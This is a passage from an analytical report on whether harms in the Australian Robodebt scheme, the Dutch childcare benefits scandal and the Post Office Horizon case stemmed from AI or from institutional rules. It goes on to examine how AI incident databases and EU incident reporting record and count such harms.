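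Besides the rule and the software, an investigator can vary whether decision-makers knew about these warnings. If Cabinet had known about the 2014 advice, it would have had to drop averaging, ask parliament to change the law retrospectively, or knowingly approve something its lawyers doubted. Dropping averaging would have prevented the unlawful debts without any change to the software.

### Officials applying the same rule

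To separate the rule's effects from the automation's, an investigator would replace the software with officials who follow the same rule. The department did something close to this in 2015, when staff manually raised debts from employers' totals if people did not respond. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists this "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" among the scheme's versions.

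| | Officials handle the cases | The online system handles most cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ask employers before raising a debt | About 20,000 reviews a year | No record |
| Average the year's income if the person does not explain | 101,563 completed reviews in 2015–16, of which 98% led to a debt | Letters to 20,000 people a week from September 2016, and more than 133,000 debts in half a year |

The figures for 2015–16 come from *Centrelink's compliance program*, a document tabled in the Australian Parliament, and the figure of 133,000 debts comes from SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected*. The table gives the numbers of reviews, letters and debts, but not how many debts were wrong, so we can't calculate the joint part by subtraction as we could for the invented agency. The 2015–16 figure may also include reviews that didn't use averaging.

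The table shows that the increase began before the online system. If the counts cover similar work, reviews rose fivefold while officials still handled them. Those reviews produced roughly 99,500 debts in a year, and the later figure of 133,000 in half a year is about 2.7 times that rate. The Australian Senate says that about 20,000 notifications a week replaced what had been a year's workload. That is a 52-fold rise, but it compares letters with completed reviews.

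The department's spending also rose, from $71.8 million in 2015–16 to $231 million in 2018–19, while completed reviews rose to 418,835. The cost per review therefore fell from about $707 to $552, a modest saving for a scheme meant to remove people from the process. The Royal Commission found that the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, which partly explains why the saving was small.

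It is harder to say what the government would have done without automation. It planned to act on 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. The expected savings depended on removing staff, so the government might never have adopted averaging on this scale if officials had had to do the work. In that case, automation was a cause of the policy as well as a way to carry it out. Cabinet papers are unlikely to settle this, because the proposal didn't mention averaging, so ministers could hardly have discussed the staffing it would need.

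The total harm is better documented than how much of it automation created and how much it amplified. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records at least $1.763 billion in unlawful claims against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each. The government promised to refund about $751 million it had already collected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The Royal Commission's figures differ slightly, at $746 million for some 381,000 people and $1.751 billion in debts written off.

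The first class action settlement added about $112 million in compensation, paid in 2022. The case was later reopened because of evidence from the Royal Commission, and in June 2026 the court approved another $475 million. The government will also pay $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million to administer the payments, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), lists among its subjects a "fiasco in public administration" and the failure of ministers and public servants to find out that the scheme was unlawful.

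### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and officials check later whether they were entitled to it. A mistake can leave a family in debt months or years after it has spent the money. From 2011, politicians pressed the benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, to focus on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

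Until the end of 2019, the agency applied the law so strictly that officials could stop a family's benefit and demand it back if a document was missing or the parents had failed to pay a small part of their share of the fees, as the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), a junior finance minister, told parliament. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the state pays €10,000, and the parents pay €1,800 of their €2,000 share. The family would owe at most €200 under a proportionate rule, but the full €10,000 under an all-or-nothing rule.

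A large debt could also lead to an accusation of "intent or gross negligence". In some periods, the agency automatically applied this label to any parent whose debt exceeded a certain amount, and it could then refuse to let her repay in instalments she could afford. This process required only a threshold and a rule, not machine learning.

The agency did use a machine-learning model to choose which applications its staff would check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the model. The agency trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Each month the model gave every application a risk score from 0 to 1, based on several dozen indicators such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider. Officials decided what to do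 with the highest-scoring applications but couldn't see why the model had selected them.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority found records of its use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said the indicator dated from 2013. The agency removed it after retraining showed it no longer helped predict errors. The authority ruled that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2022 the junior minister added that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen number, was also linked to nationality because it showed how long someone had been in the country.

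Separately, a team set up in 2013 investigated suspected organised fraud, usually by looking at childcare providers. Its members and other officials searched for applicants by nationality. In two investigations they requested data on everyone with a particular nationality. The authority judged this use of nationality discriminatory too. The searches show that people were singling out foreigners without using the model.

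Reports of the scandal often fail to distinguish these uses of nationality. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) says that officials considered dual nationality a risk factor. But the model counted a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch, so her second nationality could have harmed her only in some other way, such as through an official's search.

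| Route | Families affected | What officials did | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for a manual check | More often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality | Held back payment on new claims and asked for documents | Chose the applications |
| Strict recovery | Parents with missing documents or a small unpaid share of the fees | Stopped the benefit and reclaimed it | Sent some of these families to officials |
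| Group fraud investigations | Parents linked to a suspected provider | Examined their claims as part of a possible organised fraud | Its scores reached the team that helped decide on investigations |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | Parents with large debts, among others | Could refuse affordable instalments | None in the labelling itself |

A family could go through several of these routes in turn. The model's role in the third route became known only in April 2022, when the junior minister corrected an earlier assurance to parliament that officials had not used risk scores in these investigations.

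### Comparing the model with other ways of choosing

In total, the model selected nearly 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of them. These figures come from *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency Dienst Toeslagen's own study of what happened after selection. To find out whether officials treated the model's selections more harshly, the agency compared them with applications it had picked by other means. For childcare benefit, the comparison group was people who received large amounts.

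| | Chosen for a large benefit | Chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict recovery | 145 of 500 people later recognised as victims | 146 of 500 |
| Proportionate recovery | No record | No record |

The two figures are almost identical, which suggests that once a file reached an official, it made little difference who or what had chosen it. Officials made phone calls on 96 of the 600 childcare files chosen by the model and on 77 of the 600 in the comparison group. The one clear difference to the model's disadvantage was that officials marked 233 of its 600 files for a manual check of every future change, compared with 186 of 600 in the comparison group, though this seldom led to new demands for evidence.

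The study's design limits what it can establish. The agency deliberately sampled equal numbers of people for each outcome, whether officials had stopped the benefit, cut it heavily, cut it slightly, left it unchanged or raised it. The sample would therefore hide any tendency of the model to send officials more families whose benefit they then stopped. The agency did not judge whether the model should have selected anyone. It was also studying its own conduct, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison was not completely independent of the model, because the agency found people with large benefits by using data prepared for the model.

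One detail in the study's figures supports the view that the model's checks were not the main route to harm. In every outcome group, including people whose benefit stayed the same or rose, at least a fifth were later recognized as victims. A cut made in that check can't be what harmed the families whose benefit stayed the same or rose.

The totals support the same conclusion. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) estimates that the tax authority wrongly classed 26,000 people as deliberate frauds, under a policy that relied on an algorithm to detect risk. The agency counts about 5,500 recognised victims among everyone the model selected. Even if all of them belong to the 26,000, the model selected only about a fifth of that group. Some of the 5,500 may have been harmed in another way, since nearly three-quarters of the model's selections concerned housing benefit.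 However, the count omits anyone who was not selected individually but whom the model's scores helped to draw into a group investigation.

The lower row of the table is empty because the agency stopped using the model and gave up strict recovery at almost the same time. It last ran the model in November 2019 and gave up strict recovery at the end of that year, so there is no long period in which the model worked alongside a proportionate rule. The invented agency had the same problem. Still, a proportionate rule would have limited the harm from a mistaken selection. In the example, the family would have faced a delay, some paperwork and a cost of at most €200.

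A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 placed the responsibility widely, concluding that a majority of parliament had failed in its duties by approving poor laws and not correcting them, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). The inquiry also criticised the model for lacking statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and found that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. These harmed even people who kept all their money. For example, a non-Dutch parent with a perfect claim could still wait longer for payment because of her nationality.

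*Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (Peeters and Widlak, 2023) examines the scandal as a case of exclusion, in which officials wrongly accused people of fraud and those people then lost access to benefits. This wider view fits the evidence better than an account centred on the model, because people could be excluded in several ways that didn't require the model.

### The Post Office without AI

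The British Post Office scandal serves as a control because it didn't involve AI. From 1999 the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in its branches. Faults in Horizon could make it look as if money was missing. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable, made the people who ran the branches repay the supposed losses, and prosecuted hundreds of them. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had little access to the records they needed. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds of convictions at once.

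Software faults in Horizon produced false shortfalls that nobody at the Post Office wanted, whereas Robodebt's software averaged incomes because officials had decided it should. The Horizon prosecutions would not have happened if the faults had been removed, or if the Post Office had been willing to investigate them. They were therefore a joint harm, like the 1,500 refusals at the invented insurer, though they involved ordinary software rather than AI.

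Finding a faulty AI system and staff who trusted it too much therefore doesn't show that anything in the case depended on AI. An investigator still has to show that the fault, or the reason people failed to catch it, would not have occurred with older software. The Dutch case may still meet this test, but the control means that mass wrongful accusation is not evidence that it does.

### Whether automation changed the harm itself

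Counting debts before and after automation may miss the most important change, which is that under Robodebt a debt could exist without anyone having considered the person's case. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports the Royal Commission's conclusion that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". When an official makes a mistake about someone's income, that person can speak to the official, learn the reasons and supply missing facts. Robodebt's notices didn't explain the calculation, so people had little to put in an appeal. Because few people appealed and the tribunal's decisions were unpublished, a successful appeal didn't help others.

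This argument holds that discretion, explanation and appeal make official mistakes tolerable, and that removing all three causes a different harm than more ordinary mistakes would. Writers on the Dutch case make similar claims. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe say that algorithmic decision-making has contributed to the "emergence" of harm as well as its amplification, and describe "digital cages" in which information systems exclude people. The Georgetown Public Policy Review argues that each stage of the Dutch process set the rules for the next, so nobody assessed the individual.

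The argument is right about what people lost, but the evidence doesn't show that automation made the loss unavoidable. The department chose to omit the telephone number and the explanation, and it could have made the same choices with paper forms. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that automated systems come with a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation and published rules, so it assumed that automated systems can include these protections.

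Human involvement didn't guarantee the protections either. Dutch officials decided every case that the model selected, yet they made few telephone calls. In the childcare sample, 221 people selected by the model didn't fully answer the agency's questions, and only 71 of them received a reminder. In some procedures, officials stopped the benefit on the day they sent the reminder, though the law required them to wait. In Australia, 98% of the reviews completed in 2015–16 led to a debt, so officials seem to have rarely dismissed a case, unless they had started with the clearest ones.

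Part of the argument still holds. A manager can order a thousand officials to apply a bad rule, but some of them will complain, leak the instructions or quietly close a file that makes no sense. Software that follows fixed rules does none of these things, however many absurd debts it produces. Full automation therefore removes resistance that a manager would find hard to remove in any other way. This changes how an institution can do harm, and it is a good reason to classify debts as joint if officials would have stopped them. But rule-based software brought this change long before machine learning.

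The Dutch model made a narrower change by selecting files without giving officials a reason they could examine or reject. An official who picks a file himself can say what made him suspicious. The lack of a reason was partly the agency's choice, because it could have shown officials which indicators had raised a family's score. It had scorecards listing every indicator and its points, and it gave eight of these scorecards to the data protection authority.

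These distinctions affect which reforms would help. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the Australian reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons for such harm. With a right to an explanation, the student would have learned why she owed $5,720, but the averaging rule would have remained in place.

### Verdicts and missing records

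Robodebt was an amplified institutional harm with no AI-specific part. The averaging rule almost certainly caused the unlawful debts, since every one of them depended on it and officials applied it by hand before the online system did. Automation very probably increased their number, but the available counts are not enough to tell by how much. The department expanded the scheme without properly evaluating the 2015 manual version. If an evaluation had shown that officials caught most of the wrong debts, much of the later harm would be a joint result of the rule and the automation. Automation would also count as a much larger cause if evidence showed that ministers would have rejected averaging without the staff savings.

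In the Horizon case, faulty ordinary software and an institution that would not question it jointly caused the harm. The convictions leave little doubt about this general pattern, but individual cases are less certain where nobody kept the transaction records. Those records might have shown that a particular shortfall was real, but they could not have shown that AI caused the scandal.

In the Dutch case, strict recovery was probably the main cause of the financial ruin, and the model amplified an existing institutional harm by sending more families into that process and directing checks towards foreigners and people on low incomes. Confidence in this conclusion is moderate, and would change if the agency could trace each recognised victim back to the first check, show who or what had selected the family, and recalculate the debt under a proportionate rule. If there were many families that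 only the model would have selected, because of a pattern that no official or simple checklist would have used, that would be evidence that the AI created part of the harm. Some of the necessary records are missing because the agency did not document the model's training before March 2016, and an official deleted the results of his nationality searches, citing privacy law.

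## Reading AI incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of harms involving AI, has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which harmed tens of thousands of families in several ways. The entry is titled "Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm". A researcher who counts entries will therefore count the scandal once, as a harm caused by an algorithm, even though the strict recovery of benefits probably did more damage.

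Incident databases are still the broadest available record of AI harms. To use one well, an investigator needs to know how editors turn a news story into an entry and which stories they never see.

### From a news story to an entry

Suppose a newspaper reports that the invented insurer's model has wrongly refused treatment to 9,000 patients. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how the database would handle the story. A contributor submits the article, which becomes a *report*. An editor checks whether the database already has an entry, called an *incident ID*, for the same event. If not, the editor creates one with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the developer, the organisation or person using the system, the people harmed and the systems involved. Later articles, lawsuits and official findings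 about the same refusals become further reports under that entry.

Before creating an entry, the editor asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can she identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help to produce the harm?
4. Did somebody suffer harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, or narrowly escape it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

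The insurer's case passes all five. For the third question, Atherton and McGregor suggest a but-for test of whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. An auditor with the files could apply this test to each patient, and would find that clerks would have refused 4,000 of them anyway. An editor with a newspaper article can apply it only to the episode as a whole, which passes because the model added 5,000 refusals.

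The AI system also "need not be the sole or dominant cause". The 3,000 extra refusals under the company's rule would therefore qualify on their own, even though they are an institutional harm that AI amplified. So would the 1,500 joint refusals that a longer review would have caught and the 500 that got past even a careful reviewer. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to include harm that is "institutionally produced". Their definition of an AI system also covers human operators and organisational workflows, so "the system" in an entry may include the reviewers and their one-minute limit.

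These rules suit an archive, because a stricter test would force editors to settle disputed causes from press reports. But under these rules, a count of incidents can't show whether AI mostly creates new harms or mostly amplifies old ones. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the project has classified 1,600 incidents from the database. That figure counts the times editors found that AI had played some part in a reported harm.

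The database can't supply a baseline either, because it leaves out harms that don't involve AI. It would not include the clerks' 4,000 wrongful refusals in the year before the insurer bought the model.

### Unclear dates, repeated events and unknown causes

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents to find out what makes them hard to record. The Dutch scandal is one of its main examples. The incident might have started when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use, but the researchers could not tell exactly when that was. The end is also unclear, because families lived with the debts for years and many children went into foster care.

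Under the current guide, editors date an ongoing episode from the first harm. They must still choose between 2013, the year the tax authority gave for the start of the model's nationality indicator, and March 2016, the date of the earliest records of its use. An editor who picks either date assumes that the algorithm started the harm. Dating the entry from the first family ruined by strict recovery might give a different year.

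Paeth and colleagues also ask whether the scandal should be one entry or one for each family. If each of the estimated 26,000 people wrongly classed as frauds had an entry, those entries would outnumber the 1,600 classified incidents by about sixteen to one. If the scandal is a single entry, it has the same weight in a count of incidents as one defective court filing.

Splitting the scandal by route would separate its causes better, with one entry for the model's selections, another for strict recovery, and so on. The guide allows an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for events within it, if each is well documented and useful to find separately. But strict recovery that didn't involve the model would not qualify as an AI incident, so these entries would still leave out part of the scandal.

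Repeated events are also hard to sort into separate incidents. A translation program can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, and reports of car crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another. The AIID calls a distinct event a *variant* if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Variants are valuable evidence of where a fault lies. If the vendor of the insurer's model sold it to a second insurer without the rule on incomplete files, and the same hospital group's patients lost treatment there too, the fault would appear to lie in the model. An editor who merged the two insurers' cases into one entry would make that comparison harder to find.

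Some harms are spread so thinly that nobody can identify a victim. Paeth and colleagues discuss an entry about YouTube, whose recommendations allegedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. The database includes such cases, but the 2026 guide classifies a statistical disparity as an "issue", not an incident, until somebody can identify the events behind it. This makes institutional harm harder to record, because its first sign is often a disparity across thousands of routine decisions.

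Paeth and colleagues warn that some facts may be impossible to establish, including whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Companies may not have kept adequate logs, or somebody may have destroyed them. They don't think this is a reason to give up, since aviation and cybersecurity investigators also work with incomplete evidence. Researchers who applied the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy to AIID entries marked each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and kept the passage supporting each label, which is a good practice to copy.

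### Six mechanisms of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes six mechanisms by which the harms in the database come about, three of them intentional. These mechanisms are more informative than a simple count, but they don't correspond neatly to AI-specific, amplified and joint harm. The last column of the table below gives a provisional reading of one of Hoffmann's examples for each mechanism.

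| Mechanism | Example | What kind of harm it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Online marketplaces allegedly rigged search results to favour their own products | Amplified, if staff could have ranked the products unfairly |
| Misuse | Forum users imitated celebrities' voices to spread hateful messages | Neither amplified nor joint, since no organisation's rules were at work |
| Attacks on AI systems | People got round a chatbot's safeguards to obtain criminal instructions | Depends on whether the same instructions were available elsewhere |
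| AI failure | An Arkansas program miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of recipients | Possibly an ordinary software fault |
| Failure of human oversight | Voice software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test, and reviewers declared over half of those tests invalid | Probably joint |
| Integration harm | Starbucks' scheduling software cut costs but gave workers unpredictable hours | Probably amplified |

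Hoffmann checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. These 89 cannot all be counted as AI-specific harms, because her category includes errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias, some of which older software could reproduce. She also takes the figure to suggest that organisations keep using AI for tasks it cannot reliably perform, which is a decision managers make. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so an incident linked to AI failure may also involve a failure of oversight.

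In 48 incidents, Hoffmann had too little information to tell whether someone had built a system to do harm or misused an existing one. In other borderline cases, she assumed that the harm was unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. This convention is reasonable, but it could result in harm from some deliberate policies being classified as integration harm.

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly connected to how capable a model is. Her examples show that simple systems can do serious damage, but they can't establish how strong the connection is, because the database doesn't record how often people used each kind of system without harm.

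### Machine-made labels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes the labels for cause, which cover the responsible entity (human, AI or other), whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. About half of the incidents are labeled "intentional".

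That half does not measure institutional harm, because the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos, and a fraudster with a fake video acts deliberately without an institution behind him. The insurer would be hard to label, because it intended to refuse incomplete files but may not have intended to break its contracts. Joint harms are also hard to label by responsible entity, because there is no option for a human and an AI system together.

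The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of this approach. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, and the researchers compared eight language models' classifications with the reviewers' agreed answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two reviewers was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The models did well on the labels for cause, and all of them matched the agreed answers more often than the two reviewers matched each other.

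With ten incidents, small differences between models mean little. A larger sample would not make up for facts missing from the reports. The reviewers were told to use only the reports in the database, and the models worked from the same ones. If a journalist never found out about the rule on incomplete files, two reviewers and eight models could all agree that the insurer's software caused the refusals.

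The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies on automation even more. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, potential harms and unrelated events. If the articles about an event receive different labels, the monitor uses the most common one. The OECD counts any event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, so its definition also covers all three kinds.

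Institutional scandals often emerge over years of court cases and inquiries, but the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 77 entries in the monitor that matched its question about chatbots and self-harm in the United States in 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left three individual cases. When the paper was written, the monitor had 9,218 incidents and the AIID had 1,460, but that is no reason to think the monitor had found six times as many harms.

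### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

European Union law will create another kind of record, in which companies report incidents themselves. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the system, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The provider must report within 15 days of when it or the organisation using the system learns of the incident, within ten days if somebody has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

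The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test for causation. A malfunction counts as a cause if removing it would have prevented, or would probably have prevented, the harm "in its concrete form". Wright and Puppe's objection to describing a harm in more detail applies to that phrase. Every refusal that a model drafts differs in some way from the one a clerk would have written, so a literal reader could say that the model caused all 9,000 refusals. The guidance also accepts indirect causes, such as a wrong credit score that leads a lender to refuse a loan.

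In other respects the draft is narrower than the AIID's guide. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. If the Act applied to the invented insurer, its vendor could argue that the 7,000 refusals under the company's rule were not a deviation, because the model did what the insurer wanted. The draft also excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users, so the vendor might blame the reviewers for the 1,500 refusals they missed. A regulator could answer that mistakes are predictable when reviewers have one minute per file. Still, a collection built on these rules would probably contain relatively more faults in AI systems and fewer institutional policies than the AIID.

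The reporting duty does not apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice, gave August 2026 as the start, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that later amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, incident reporting will now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as employment and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bank still lists the guidance as a draft.

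Even then, researchers may not see the reports, because no authority has a mandate to combine or publish them, as Mengesha and colleagues note. But a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. If providers comply, this should help investigators, who may be able to rerun disputed cases on the version that handled them.

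### Which harms reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through before it appears in an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it, and pass the record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

A chatbot's shocking answer can pass all six in a day, because the user has a screenshot and the company is famous. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses coverage gets a letter that may not mention software. She may assume the refusal is correct, and the insurer holds the records that would show otherwise. Newspapers are unlikely to report her case unless a lawsuit or leak reveals thousands like it.

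Small differences at each filter multiply. If 80% of chatbot failures pass each of the six filters, about 26% (0.8⁶) reach the database. If only half of wrongful administrative decisions pass each one, about 1.6% (0.5⁶) do. Then 1,000 chatbot failures would produce about 262 entries, and 10,000 wrongful decisions would produce about 156. A reader would conclude that chatbot failures were more common, although there were ten times as many wrongful decisions.

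These percentages are invented, but Atherton and McGregor expect a bias in this direction. They say the database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and may under-represent harms inside private organisations or in ordinary administration. Hoffmann likewise suspects the database understates integration harm. Its contents also depend on who submits articles. Of the 5,866 submissions the AIID had received when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submitted stories they happened to read.

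An investigator can't assume that multiplying the institutional cases by some factor will correct the bias. The layout fault in the insurer's model is AI-specific, yet it would be at least as hard to notice as the rule on incomplete files, while large institutional scandals attract years of coverage. An investigator can say with confidence only that routine institutional harm is likely to be missing, and nobody knows how much of it there is.

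### Counting incidents against use

To tell whether a rising number of reports means that AI is becoming more dangerous, an investigator needs an *exposure denominator*, the number of uses, decisions or people against which to count the incidents. Suppose reports about one kind of system double from 200 to 400 in a year, while its use triples from 10 million to 30 million decisions. The reported rate falls by a third, from 20 to about 13.3 per million decisions.

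That calculation assumes people report the same share of harms in both years. If they reported 10% of harms in the first year, the true trend depends on the share they reported in the second.

| Share reported in year 2 | Harms in year 1 | Harms in year 2 | Harms per million decisions | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as before | 2,000 | 4,000 | 200 → 133 | Down by a third |
| 20%, after heavy press coverage | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 → 67 | Down by two thirds |
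| 5%, after the press loses interest | 2,000 | 8,000 | 200 → 267 | Up by a third |

The same 400 reports could therefore come from a much safer system or a more dangerous one. The rate would be the same if the share reported fell to about 6.7%.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a real rate from other data. They looked at conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm from a chatbot, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They combined figures from OpenAI with estimates of chatbot use, and estimated that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%.

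The result depends on other companies' chatbots and users resembling OpenAI's. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they gave a weight of 58.6% to use rising while harm per conversation fell, and 9.8% to both rising. For the remaining 31.6%, they could not classify the trend. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks at all, partly because attackers don't disclose their activity and failed attacks go unreported.

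The choice of denominator also affects how much of an institution's contribution is visible. Suppose the insurer's managers require approval for more treatments, and requests triple. Wrongful refusals triple too, but the rate per decision stays at 9%. That rate measures the model's performance well but leaves out the managers' choice to use the model three times as often, so an investigator should also report harm per insured patient.

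### Recoding a sample of entries

Since the existing labels don't separate the three kinds of harm, an investigator has to go back to the sources and code them herself. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Save a dated copy of the database, because editors add, merge and relabel entries, and draw a random sample from it.
2. Set aside cases in which no organisation's rules, incentives or staff played a part, such as a lone fraudster's fake video, and report how many there were.
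3. Split any entry that contains harms with different mechanisms. The insurer's entry would become at least three cases.
4. Collect court judgments, audits and inquiry reports as well as the news articles, and give two coders the same file.
5. Have each coder answer the replacement questions alone with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", quote the evidence, and mark each answer as known or inferred.
6. Derive the label from the answers by a fixed rule.
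7. Calculate how far the coders agreed before they discuss their differences, and keep both original sets of answers.

The replacement questions are about the kind of harm, not the number of cases. The coder first asks whether staff under the same rules and pressures would have caused the same kind of harm. If not, she asks whether older software would have caused it. If neither would have, she asks whether the AI system would still have caused it in a careful organisation, such as one that gave reviewers enough time.

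| Staff would have done it | Older software would have done it | Harm remains in a careful organisation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Amplified institutional harm |
| No | Yes | Not needed | Ordinary software fault |
| No | No | Yes | AI-specific risk |
| No | No | No | Joint harm |

If a coder cannot answer a question needed to classify an incident, she labels it "cannot tell". Robodebt and the Post Office scandal are good practice cases because official inquiries have established many of the facts. The label for Robodebt should be "amplified", because officials had already averaged incomes by hand. The label for the Post Office's false shortfalls should be "ordinary software fault", however badly the institution behaved afterwards.

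Suppose the investigator draws 200 entries, sets half of them aside, and has 100 cases left after splitting. To keep the example small, none is an ordinary software fault. The coders' labels are:

| | Coder B: amplified | Coder B: AI-specific | Coder B: joint | Coder B: cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: amplified | 18 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Coder A: AI-specific | 2 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Coder A: joint | 5 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
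| Coder A: cannot tell | 3 | 2 | 4 | 21 |

The two coders agree on 18 + 12 + 9 + 21 = 60 of the 100 cases. They would have agreed on about 25.8% of cases by chance, given how often each used each label. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.60 − 0.258) ÷ (1 − 0.258) = 0.46, which researchers usually call moderate.

The coders agreed less about "joint" cases than the overall figure suggests. At least one coder chose "joint" in 34 cases, but both chose it in only nine. The investigator should therefore be especially cautious about any claim of joint harm, and should check whether the coders disagreed about the facts or about what a "careful organisation" would do. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced differences between coders of AIID entries but did not remove them.

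After discussion, the coders might classify 28 cases as amplified, 18 as AI-specific and 19 as joint, and leave 35 unclassified. Anywhere from none to all of the unclassified cases could be amplified, so the amplified share lies between 28% and 63%. The range for AI-specific cases is 18% to 53%. Because these ranges overlap, the coders cannot tell from the sample which kind is more common, even before allowing for sampling error. Dropping the 35 unclassified cases would put the amplified share at 43% (28 of 65), but would hide this uncertainty. Any result would also describe only the cases that reached the database, which has gaps in its coverage.

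### What a database would need to record

Coders would have to say "cannot tell" less often if entries included the facts that the replacement questions require. The AIID's main tags identify the developer, the user, the harmed parties and the systems, but have no place for the rule that staff followed or for what happened before the organisation adopted AI. A database that supported recoding would need these fields:

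| Field | What to record | Why a coder needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier practice | Who did the task before, with what tools, and how often they made the same mistake | To judge what staff or older software would have done |
| Rule or incentive | The wording of the policy, any targets, and the date they took effect | To find an institutional cause |
| Human review | Time per case, the information shown, and how often reviewers overruled the system | To recognise a joint harm |
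| System | Version, whether it learned from data, and whether logs and a working copy survive | To rerun disputed cases |
| Dates | Separate dates for the rule, the system, the first harm and the correction | To avoid building a cause into the choice of date |
| Extent | People harmed, decisions made and people within the system's reach | To calculate rates |
| Links | The same system at other organisations, and other systems under the same rule | To see whether the harm follows the model or the rule |
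| Coders' answers | Each coder's answer, the evidence, and whether it is known or inferred | To measure agreement and revise the label later |

The AI Incident Database already hosts an individual annotator's CSET labels as a separate set, so it could also store two coders' answers separately.

The fields about the organisation are the hardest to fill. News reports seldom include the error rate from before AI was introduced, and Europe's reporting duty falls mainly on providers of AI systems. The insurer's vendor would know which version of the model was running, but it would have to get the number of patients that clerks used to refuse from the insurer.

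## Recognising harms that originate in the AI system

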